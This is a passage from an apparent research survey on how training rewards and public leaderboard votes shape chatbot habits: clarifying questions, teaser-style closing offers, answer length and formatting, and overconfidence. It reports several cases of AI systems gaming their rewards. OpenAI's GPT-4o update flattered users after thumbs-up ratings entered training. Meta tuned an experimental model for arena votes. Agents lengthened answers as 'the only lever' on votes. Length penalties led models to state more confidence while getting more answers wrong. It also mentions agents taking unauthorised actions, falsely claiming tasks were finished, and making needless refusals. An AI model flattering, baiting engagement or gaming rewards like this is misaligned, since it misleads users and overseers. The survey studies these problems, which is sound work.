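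The gap between noticing ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than it appears from these numbers, because most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. A model that asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous would ask many needless questions. The models were also old for 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the newest.

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, found the same habit when they tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ambiguous factual questions, database queries and chart requests. A simulated user held a fixed list of preferences, such as whether "senior" staff meant the oldest or the highest-ranking, and revealed one only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. Without special instructions, both models usually attempted an answer immediately. They averaged 0.8 to 1.2 wrong assumptions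 per conversation, depending on the task.

Telling GPT-5.4 to ask when a request was ambiguous replaced this problem with another. The table shows averages per conversation for the factual questions. A clean conversation has no wrong assumptions, repeated questions or irrelevant questions.

| Instruction to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
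| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 32% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 25% |
| Detailed prompt based on past mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 39% |

The simple instruction cut the share of clean conversations from 36% to 17% for database queries but raised it from 20% to 30% for charts. The detailed prompt, which Dutta and colleagues refined on 600 conversations from the same three tasks, did best on all three. So the model can ask useful questions, and part of the difficulty is telling it when to stop. Every request was ambiguous, so the test didn't measure how often the instructions would cause needless questions about clear requests.

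Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, run inside a program called a harness, which controls what the model sees and manages its use of tools. The harness also affects how often an agent asks for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred information in 48 tasks and ran five models in each of four harnesses. The rate of clarifying questions varied more between harnesses than between models, so training alone can't explain how often an agent asks.

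They also found that asking did little to help when the instructions left out or blurred a restriction, such as which files the agent must not open. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists. With these instructions, agents completed almost as many tasks as before, but their compliance with the restrictions fell by 73 percentage points.

Health consultations show most clearly that doing what users ask differs from finding out what they haven't said. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in conversations with simulated patients. GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 out of 100 for meeting the needs that patients expressed, but only 41.0 for covering the points that a good consultation should ask about. MiniMax M3 had the highest coverage, 62.3, and scored 80.1 on expressed needs. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.0 on coverage and 99.7 on expressed needs, so a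 model can do fairly well on both.

### How often users follow a suggestion

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of how users respond to an assistant's suggestions. It draws on ChatGPT histories donated by 300 recruited participants in the United States and Europe, who obtained them through their legal right to a copy of their data. The histories contain 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, with 825,000 turns, each a user's message and ChatGPT's reply.

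GPT-4o then labelled each turn by whether ChatGPT ended with a follow-up question or a request for information, and whether the user went along with it. ChatGPT made no such suggestion in 57.1% of turns. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns and didn't follow one in 24.6%, so they followed about 43% of the suggestions ChatGPT made.

Users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions in about 11% of conversations before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and in almost 50% afterwards. They did so most often when they treated ChatGPT as a companion (42% of these conversations) and least often when they treated it as an adviser (25%).

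Conversations with followed suggestions were also longer. Karnam and colleagues take this as a sign that suggestions deepen engagement, but a longer conversation also has more chances to include a followed suggestion. If every turn had an independent 18.3% chance of containing one, 33% of two-turn conversations and 87% of ten-turn conversations would include at least one, even if suggestions never prolonged a conversation. For the same reason, longer conversations could explain part of the rise from 11% to almost 50%.

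The participants were heavy users, with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity each, so the percentages may not apply to people who use ChatGPT occasionally. GPT-4o's labels for suggestions matched the researchers' labels in 75% of the turns they checked. The labels also count answering a clarifying question as following a suggestion, but clarifying questions were rare in other studies, so most of the suggestions were probably something else. Each label depends on the user's next message, so the data omit suggestions that users ignored by leaving, which makes the take-up rate look higher than it was. The data don't show why ChatGPT began making more suggestions that users followed.

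### The dispute over engagement

Critics of closing offers see them as a way to hold users' attention. In May 2025, Kevin Systrom, a co-founder of Instagram, accused AI companies of building chatbots to inflate engagement figures rather than give useful answers. According to NDTV's *Instagram Co-Founder Slams AI Companies For 'Juicing Engagement' Through Chatbots* (2025), he called this intentional. OpenAI replied by pointing TechCrunch to its published rules for model behaviour, under which a model may ask for details it lacks but should usually attempt an answer first. That reply defends clarifying questions, but Systrom was complaining about questions that come after an answer. The Atlantic took up the criticism of closing offers in September 2025.

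The complaints grew in early 2026, when the endings of ChatGPT's replies began to resemble clickbait. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reported that some users asked for the promised information and never got it, or found that it didn't exist. The article linked the change to GPT-5.4 and its focus on long conversations, but noted that it might not be deliberate.

On 16 March 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced an update that "reduces teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The update was for GPT-5.3 Instant, so the problem wasn't specific to the newer GPT-5.4. The notes show that OpenAI wanted to reduce the habit, but they don't explain how it arose.

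OpenAI's examples mix ordinary offers with teasers, and the two should be judged differently. An assistant that says "If you want, I can turn this into a shopping list" is telling users about something they may not have known they could ask for. A teaser holds back part of the answer so that users have to ask again. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which uses a language model to detect unwanted engagement tactics, defines a cliffhanger partly as deliberately withholding information that the assistant could have given at once. By that standard, an ordinary closing offer is harmless if the answer before it is complete.

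### Possible causes, and a test that seems to be missing

Raters may like closing offers, which can make an answer seem attentive. The UltraFeedback figures are slight evidence against this, but they come from GPT-4's ratings and cover all questions. Even if raters are indifferent, a habit that a model learned from its example dialogues could survive preference training, because the ratings would not discourage it.

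Rewards based on continued use would favour offers of more help much more directly. If a developer rewarded a model whenever the user sent another message, an offer that users accept two times in five could earn a lot of reward, whether or not it helped them. Training on users' ratings has a weaker form of this effect, because a user can rate an answer highly without continuing the conversation.

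The offers may also come from the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the user's first message. A system prompt can change a model's style without retraining, and OpenAI used one in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. If the system prompt causes the offers, they should become much rarer when the same model answers without it.

Systrom alleges that the cause is deliberate product design. That would have to work through one of these routes: a company that wanted more closing offers could write them into the example dialogues, tell raters to prefer them, reward continued use, or ask for them in the system prompt. The text would look the same if nobody had intended it, so the answers alone can't show whether the company did.

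There seems to be no published test of whether reward models or arena voters favour closing offers. It would be easy to run on reward models, using the same approach that Fein and colleagues used for hedges. Take a set of complete answers, add an offer to each, and compute

Δ = r(x, answer + offer) − r(x, answer)

An average Δ of 0.2 would mean that the reward model predicts raters will choose the version with the offer 55% of the time. A small β would amplify this slight preference.

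The offer also makes the answer longer, so the test needs a third version that ends with a neutral sentence of the same length. Researchers should score ordinary offers and teasers separately. Showing the same pairs to people would reveal whether a reward model had learned their preference for offers or exaggerated it. Researchers could find out when the habit begins by counting closing offers at each checkpoint of an open model such as Tülu 3, without a system prompt. If the offers are already common after supervised fine-tuning, raters' preferences can't have started the habit.

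## Which style wins votes on public leaderboards and how rankings affect training

Arenas are public websites where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which by its own account started as a PhD research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The site had about 240,000 votes when *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described it. By 2026, Arena counted more than 82 million votes across all its leaderboards.

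These votes are evidence of which responses people choose when they ask their own questions, and developers can use them to select and train models.

### From votes to scores

Arena's scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies reward models. Each chat model has a single strength s for all its answers, and the probability that model A beats model B is σ(s_A − s_B). A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once. Arena then multiplies each strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between them, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

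These scores reward style and content alike. In August 2024, the research group that ran the site introduced a way to separate them, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers to the regression:

P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z's are differences in length (in tokens) and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The regression estimates the coefficients γ from the votes, together with the strengths. For a feature f, such as length, the difference is

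z = normalise((f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B))

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the lengths makes it relative. A 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The result is always 0.33 when one answer is twice as long as the other.

LMSYS did not define "normalise" in its post, but two later studies that build on the method describe it as standardisation, or dividing by the standard deviation across all battles. One unit of z is therefore one standard deviation of the relative difference. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, an answer one unit longer than its rival would be 1.86 times as long.

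In April 2025, the coefficient for length was 0.238. If two models are equally strong and their answers have the same formatting, an answer that is one unit longer wins about 56% of the time (σ(0.238)). This advantage equals about 41 points on Arena's scale, so style control would lower the score of a model whose answers are typically one unit longer than its opponents' by that amount, compared with a model of average length.

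*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which starts in July 2025, has no entry up to late October 2026 that reverses this. It records an exception for models that search the web, whose leaderboard Arena returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena added two more corrections for battles that start inside an ordinary chat, one for voters' preference for the answer on the left and one for models from the same company as the earlier replies.

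### The rankings of 2024

The first style-controlled ranking is now outdated, but it explains why some small models ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low, a question LMSYS wanted to answer at the time. The table shows ranks before and after style control, for all prompts and for hard ones.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
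| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be long, so the higher coefficient includes part of the preference for long answers.

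A style feature with a small coefficient can still affect one model's rank. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, reports that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable.

### Cheerful answers

By early 2025, many new models sounded more enthusiastic, and LMArena tested whether this won votes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which it published in April 2025, used a Gemini model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and then added tone and emoji count to the style-control regression.

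| Tone | Coefficient | Wins against neutral answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 63.7% |
| Positive | 0.015 | 58.6% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | – |
| Negative | −0.043 | 36.1% |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 54.0% |

The win rates suggest a strong preference for cheerful answers, but they aren't adjusted for which model wrote the answer or how long it was. The coefficients are adjusted for both, and they show a much smaller preference. The gap between very positive and neutral is 0.054, which would give the cheerful answer about 51% of the votes if one unit meant a complete change of tone. LMArena did not explain how it scaled tone, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, which is practically zero.

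Surprisingly, very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. In the post's examples, the very negative answer flatly rejects a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, while the negative answer lectures the user about an unnecessary detail in a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong. If these examples are typical, voters may have been responding to correctness more than to tone.

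When the regression controlled for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

### What French voters chose

The largest recent analysis is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026). It covers 116 models and about 137,000 votes in French with a clear winner, and it includes only text that was visible when the person voted. The votes come from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened in October 2024. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA.

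The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. In every column, the regression controls for which models wrote the answers. The last column uses the 127,000 votes that had every measurement available.

| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
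| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

Almost every estimate shrinks as more features enter the regression, because long answers also tend to have more headers, lists and bold text. The effect of lists nearly disappears, while the effects of bold text and varied vocabulary weaken least. Vocabulary is measured as the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch. Even these effects are modest, since a 16.8% increase in the odds of winning raises a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to about 54%.

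The figure for length isn't comparable with Arena's, although it looks smaller. Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the raw difference in token counts, whereas Arena standardises the relative difference.

The effect of length was much larger among shorter answers, where one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, than among longer ones, where it raised them by only 6.3%. The median answer had 691 tokens. If these French votes reflect a real preference for longer answers, training on arena votes could make answers much longer than the 200 tokens at which Zhao and colleagues' reward models stopped favouring length.

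In a regression with only the formatting features, bold text raised the odds of winning a vote by 30.1% when people voted after one exchange and by 7.4% when they voted after several. People may rely less on formatting once they have seen more of a model's answers, but users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

Adjusting for every feature moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th without style control and first with it.

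### Ten models trained by agents

*RSI Arena* has the newest votes, from October 2026. Ten AI agents each turned the same Nvidia base model into a chat assistant. People at a conference and online then compared these assistants with each other and with Nvidia's own chat version.

The longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes that had a clear winner and answers of different lengths. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

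Some of this is because voters sensibly prefer an answer that works. The lowest-rated model, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had a median answer length of 473 characters, and a fifth of its answers had fewer than 150. Such a model will lose to longer answers even if voters don't care about length. Huang and colleagues therefore also ran Arena's regression, which accounts for which model wrote each answer. They repeated it on a second round of votes a few days later, after the agents had trained their models further.

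| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The coefficient for length corresponds to a 54% chance of winning in the first round, where its 95% interval (−0.036 to 0.370) includes zero, and to a 60% chance in the second, where the interval excludes zero. Bold text showed the opposite pattern. There were too few votes, about 800 in the first round and 1,100 in the second, for the regression to reliably divide the preference between features that appear together.

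Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also describes strong preferences for length and formatting among the users of a separate arena. The general pattern has therefore appeared on several sites, although the coefficients for individual features vary.

### Longer, or just better?

These regressions, like the correlations between length and reward, can't show whether voters prefer length itself or the content that often comes with it. Controlling for which model wrote an answer removes differences in average quality between models, but the quality of a model's answers also varies from one question to the next.

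Suppose an extra unit of padding raises an answer's score by 0.10. Suppose also that answers one unit longer tend to be more complete, and that voters' preference for completeness adds another 0.14. A regression that includes length but not completeness will give length a coefficient of about 0.24. Style control then subtracts the whole amount, so a model loses points for the completeness of its answers as well as for padding.

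LMSYS made this point in 2024, using the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and more accurate. It planned randomised trials to measure the effects properly. Zilinskas and colleagues still recommend such trials in 2026. An arena would randomly add or remove formatting while keeping the content the same, as researchers have already done with reward models and small groups of raters.

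One indirect check of style control is whether it brings a ranking closer to tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for the 38 models that appeared in both. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. When they repeated this with six individual benchmarks, the ranking adjusted for formatting had a lower correlation than the raw ranking every time, but the differences were all small enough to be chance. These results give no sign that style control makes the ranking a better guide to ability, and a slight hint that it removes some useful information.

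The style-controlled ranking is still more useful to a developer who plans to change a model's style anyway, for example with an instruction to be brief. A developer who wants to know whether people will like the model's answers should look at the raw ranking, since people see answers with their formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

### Nobody seems to have counted the hedges

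The published analyses of arena votes described here cover length, formatting, emojis, cheerfulness, readability and vocabulary, but not expressed confidence. LMArena's tone categories don't capture it either, because "The answer is 1912" and "It may have been 1912" would both count as neutral.

The evidence that confident answers win arena votes therefore comes from examples and from experiments with other raters. The experiments make the claim plausible, since raters missed more errors in assertive answers and reward models scored hedged answers lower. But arena voters differ from paid raters because they usually ask their own questions and may know enough to notice a mistake.

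The missing test of how hedging affects votes would be easy to run. LMArena has published 140,000 conversations with votes and the code behind its leaderboards, including the extension for style features. A researcher could count phrases such as "I'm not sure" in both answers, compute z for hedges as for lists, and add it to the regression. A coefficient of −0.2 would mean that an answer with one unit more hedging wins 45% of the time against an equally strong model.

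Interpreting the result would be harder. If arena models hedge more often when they are wrong, as the models Sadi and colleagues tested did, careful voters would choose hedged answers less often simply because those answers are wrong more often. The researcher would have to check the facts and compare pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong.

### Surge AI's critique

Surge AI has harshly criticized Arena, arguing that voters skim for two seconds and choose whatever looks impressive. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer claimed that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Surge AI believes that answer won because it looked more confident.

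Surge AI sells human-labelled data to AI developers, so it benefits if they conclude that free votes from the public are worthless. Its criticism could still be right, but the evidence is thin. If every vote had been a choice between two answers, coin flips would have disagreed with Surge AI about half the time. A 52% disagreement rate would then mean that the votes contained no useful information, or that the 500 were unusually close or difficult. Voters can also declare a tie, which makes disagreement more likely. Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes or how often its own reviewers disagreed with each other. The cake pan example shows that a wrong answer can win, but it doesn't show that the answer won because of its tone.

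*RSI Arena* casts doubt on the idea that people prefer long answers because they aren't paying attention. The longer answer won 72% of the time, even though Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the voter had time to read both answers, and voters rejected an off-topic answer in 100 of 102 attention checks.

Arena already corrects for length and formatting, the features Surge AI complains about most. Its changelog also lists several quality-control measures, although Surge AI writes that the site has none. Since July 2025, Arena has limited how often the most repeated prompts count and discarded conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to. Since September 2025, it has removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

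Filters can remove careless voters, and style control can subtract the average effect of length, but neither can detect when a careful voter believes a false statement. If two answers have the same length and layout, and voters choose the false one because it sounds sure, their votes raise the model's score without any correction. Arena has started to supplement votes with other measures. Its leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, uses signs such as whether users correct the model, and in October 2026 it added an index of failures, including unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

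### Choosing a model by its votes

A ranking can influence models before any training on votes, because a developer can test several versions and release the one voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that large companies tested many versions on Arena. It identified 27 private models from Meta in March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

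The paper's main objection is statistical. A score based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, so the highest of many scores is usually too high. Suppose a developer tests ten identical models, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score will be about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

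Arena replied that the margins of error of those two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. It also disputed the size of the advantage. The paper's simulations give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and elsewhere about 50 points from twenty, which can't both hold under the same assumptions, since testing more versions can't lower the gain. Arena put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

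Arena's argument about luck is sound, but selection for real differences between versions matters more for the style of chat models. If versions differ in style, the one that voters prefer will keep winning with fresh votes. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, though their margins of error again overlapped a little. Arena maintains that any sizeable lasting gain has to come from a substantially better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is true if "better" means more popular with voters, but by that definition a version that is no more accurate is also better if voters prefer its longer answers and extra bold text.

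Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model and receive the results privately. Arena now marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. This addresses scores that are high by luck, but not the selection of versions for their style. Only style control reduces that selection, and only for the features it includes.

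### Training on arena conversations

The same policy also affects training more directly, because when Arena tests an unreleased model, it shares conversations with the developer "to help them improve their models". Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all arena data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the battles, not 8.8% as it understood the paper to say. The dispute is mostly about definitions, since the paper's lower figure covers only models whose data and code are also open. Adding the models with open weights gives 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%.

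To measure the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of arena conversations. With no arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts. With 70% arena data, it won 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that the result doesn't show that a model would rise on the real leaderboard, because a language model, not people, judges ArenaHard. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model became better at the kinds of question people ask in the arena or learned a style that the judge rates highly.

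The available documents show that developers receive arena conversations and that training on them can raise scores on a related test. They don't show how much any company uses these conversations, or whether it trains on the votes.

If a company did fit a reward model to the votes, a weak preference for length could have a large effect on the trained model. With the length coefficient of 0.238, a longer answer wins 56% of the time against an equally good one. Reinforcement learning with β = 0.1 would raise the odds from 1.27 to about 11, so a model that used to write both answers equally often would write the longer one 92% of the time. The company could prevent much of this by including length as a variable in the fit, as Arena does, and then leaving it out of the reward.

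### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

The clearest case of a company adapting a model to voters came in April 2025. Meta had entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a different version from the one it released to the public. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which doesn't name the company, one of the 27 private versions had led to a public entry in second place.

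After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the released version to the site. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then tightened its rules, and its current policy requires a developer who gets a score before release to confirm in writing that the public model will be identical.

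LMArena documented that Meta had customised the model for human preference. Surge AI goes further, writing that Meta tuned it specifically to dominate the leaderboard. Surge AI describes an answer to "what time is it?" that used bulleted options, bold text and emojis but never gave the time. The separate entry and the many private tests make Surge AI's claim plausible, but LMArena did not address Meta's aim or training method in its statement. Meta may have rewarded votes directly in training, or chosen among versions that differed for other reasons. The model's fall after LMArena controlled for tone and emojis fits either possibility.

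### Agents that learned from votes

Companies keep their training recipes secret, but the second round of *RSI Arena* shows what can happen when a developer gets arena votes and is told to improve its model. Each of the ten agents received 213 to 276 of its own model's battles, with the votes, and three more days to train it. Huang and colleagues didn't tell the agents that voters preferred longer answers.

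One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its system prompt and training examples to get longer answers. Another used a reward model to choose its prompts and checkpoints. By the agent's own measurement, that model predicted votes about as well as length alone did. Agents also used the feedback to fix real faults, such as incomplete answers, repetition and needless refusals.

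In the second round, five of the ten models wrote longer answers and five wrote shorter ones. With style control, the models that wrote more gained an average of 66 points relative to Nvidia's model, and those that wrote less gained 22. The two rounds had different questions, which also affects length. Much of the difference in gains comes from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which went from a median of 61 tokens to 508 and gained 172 points. Many of its earlier answers had probably been too short to be useful, so the added length fixed a problem as much as it exploited a preference for longer answers.

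Among the other models, longer answers were neither necessary nor sufficient for gaining points. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before. The median answer from GPT-6 Astra's model fell from 519 tokens to 305, and the model stayed level with Nvidia's model. Kimi K3's model wrote longer answers and lost 13 points. Across all ten models, gains in votes were not clearly related to gains on benchmarks.

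### When user ratings became a reward

Companies can also collect votes in their own products, and OpenAI has documented using them in training. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited this behaviour. It also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

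Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the results of standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, so OpenAI released it. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured the same kind of approval, from the same kind of people, that the new reward was based on.

The ratings came from ChatGPT users, not a public leaderboard, and OpenAI named them as one of several causes. The episode also concerned agreement and flattery, not length or a confident tone. To show that votes make models sound confident, researchers would still need to find that voters prefer a confident tone and then trace how that preference affects training.

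## What happens when one habit is penalised

Developers who want to remove a habit usually change the reward and train again, so each attempt also tests what caused the habit. If answers get shorter once the reward stops favouring length, the reward was contributing to their length. But a length penalty can also change how often a model is right and how much confidence its answers express, and someone who measures only length will miss those changes.

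### Three ways to take length out of a reward

The simplest way is to deduct points for every token. With r for the reward model's score and n for the number of tokens, the new reward is

r′ = r − λ · n/100

so an answer loses λ points per 100 tokens. This works with any reward model and needs no new data, but it charges the same price for a necessary warning as for padding. Park and colleagues built a similar penalty into DPO, and it did shorten answers. On Reddit summaries with β = 0.05, though, it lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues did not consider the drop statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is. At other values of β, the changes were small enough to be noise.

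*ODIN* (2024) uses a more selective method. Its reward model has two outputs, one for the preference for length and one for quality, and reinforcement learning uses only the quality output. Zhang and colleagues later used a two-output reward model for lists.

Discarding the length output assumes that length never matters. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that it depends on the question, since a request for an explanation may need a longer answer than a question about a single fact. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps both outputs and learns a weight w from the question:

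r(x, y) = r_quality(x, y) + w(x) · r_length(x, y)

ODIN is the case where w is zero for every question. Bu and colleagues compared the two methods on WebGPT data with Vicuna-7B, an older open model. They also tested balancing the data so that length no longer predicted the raters' choice, as Singhal and colleagues had done. GPT-4o judged each trained model's answers against those of a model trained with the uncorrected reward.

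| Reward model | Agrees with raters | Errors where raters chose the longer answer | Errors where raters chose the shorter answer | Tokens after training | Wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19% | 64% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45% | 39% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30% | 47% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

All three corrections shortened the answers, so the reward model's preference for length was one reason the answers were long here. Balancing the data cut them to well below the 198 tokens the model used before reinforcement learning, and they did poorly with the judge. ODIN used a fifth fewer tokens and won nearly as many comparisons as it lost, although its reward model agreed with raters less often. ALBM shortened answers less but won more comparisons than it lost.

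The two columns of errors sort pairs by what raters chose, not by the kind of question, so they are weaker evidence that ALBM learned which questions need long answers. A better test used questions from several Reddit forums. ALBM relied more on length in the forums where people's ratings correlated more strongly with length, while ODIN relied little on length in any forum.

Bu and colleagues' comparison may also understate ODIN's performance. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of ODIN's original tests, models trained with it scored higher than ordinary ones at the same answer length. Bu and colleagues compared models at the same training step, when ODIN's answers were shorter, and a judge that favours length would score them lower for that.

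### Shorter answers, more overconfidence

The covariance rule shows why a length penalty affects other habits. Let g be any feature of an answer, such as the number of hedges. With the new reward, the average of g changes with 1/β at the rate

Cov(g, r) − (λ/100) · Cov(g, n)

If answers with more hedges tend to be longer, the length penalty pushes hedging down. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds about nine tokens, so at λ = 8 it lowers an answer's score by 0.72 points, on top of anything the reward model deducts for the hedge itself.

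Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, using GRPO with such a penalty. The score came from a Skywork reward model that Fein and colleagues had found to penalise hedges heavily. Lamparth's team set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated each setting with four random seeds, for 12 runs of 600 steps each. They then asked the models 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, requesting a probability with each answer, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

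| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. At λ = 8, the model also stated higher confidence, even though it got many more trivia questions wrong. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty, not ordinary RLHF, caused the change in this experiment. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which a correction removes one bias from the reward and training exploits another instead.

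However, most of the extra overconfidence comes from lost accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 at λ = 0 to 43 at λ = 8. The drop in accuracy accounts for 15 of those points and a rise in stated confidence for the other 4. MMLU scores held steady, so the model probably hadn't lost knowledge in general, but the experiment doesn't show why it did worse when it had to produce an answer itself.

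Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedges and so steered the model towards confident wording, which reward models score highly. This explanation fits the covariance rule, but they did not count refusals or test whether the reward model's preference for confidence grew more important during training.

Two features of the design limit what can be concluded about RLHF. Meta had already put the starting model through post-training, and it was 25 points overconfident before the experiment began. The unpenalised runs therefore show that 600 more steps added no overconfidence, but they don't rule out RLHF as a cause of the original overconfidence. Those runs also lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so a length penalty had little to correct. At λ = 4, where answers were about as long as the starting model's, the effects on confidence and accuracy were at or near the edge of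 statistical significance. The clear harm came at λ = 8, which made answers much shorter than the starting model's.

A length penalty could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, though, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the model dropped a correct answer when a user objected.

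### Why a fixed test set can't show the substitution

Developers normally test a corrected reward model on a benchmark of existing answers, checking whether its scores still correlate with length and whether it still ranks good answers above bad ones. But a reward model can pass both checks and still train a worse chat model, because the result also depends on what the chat model tends to write when training starts.

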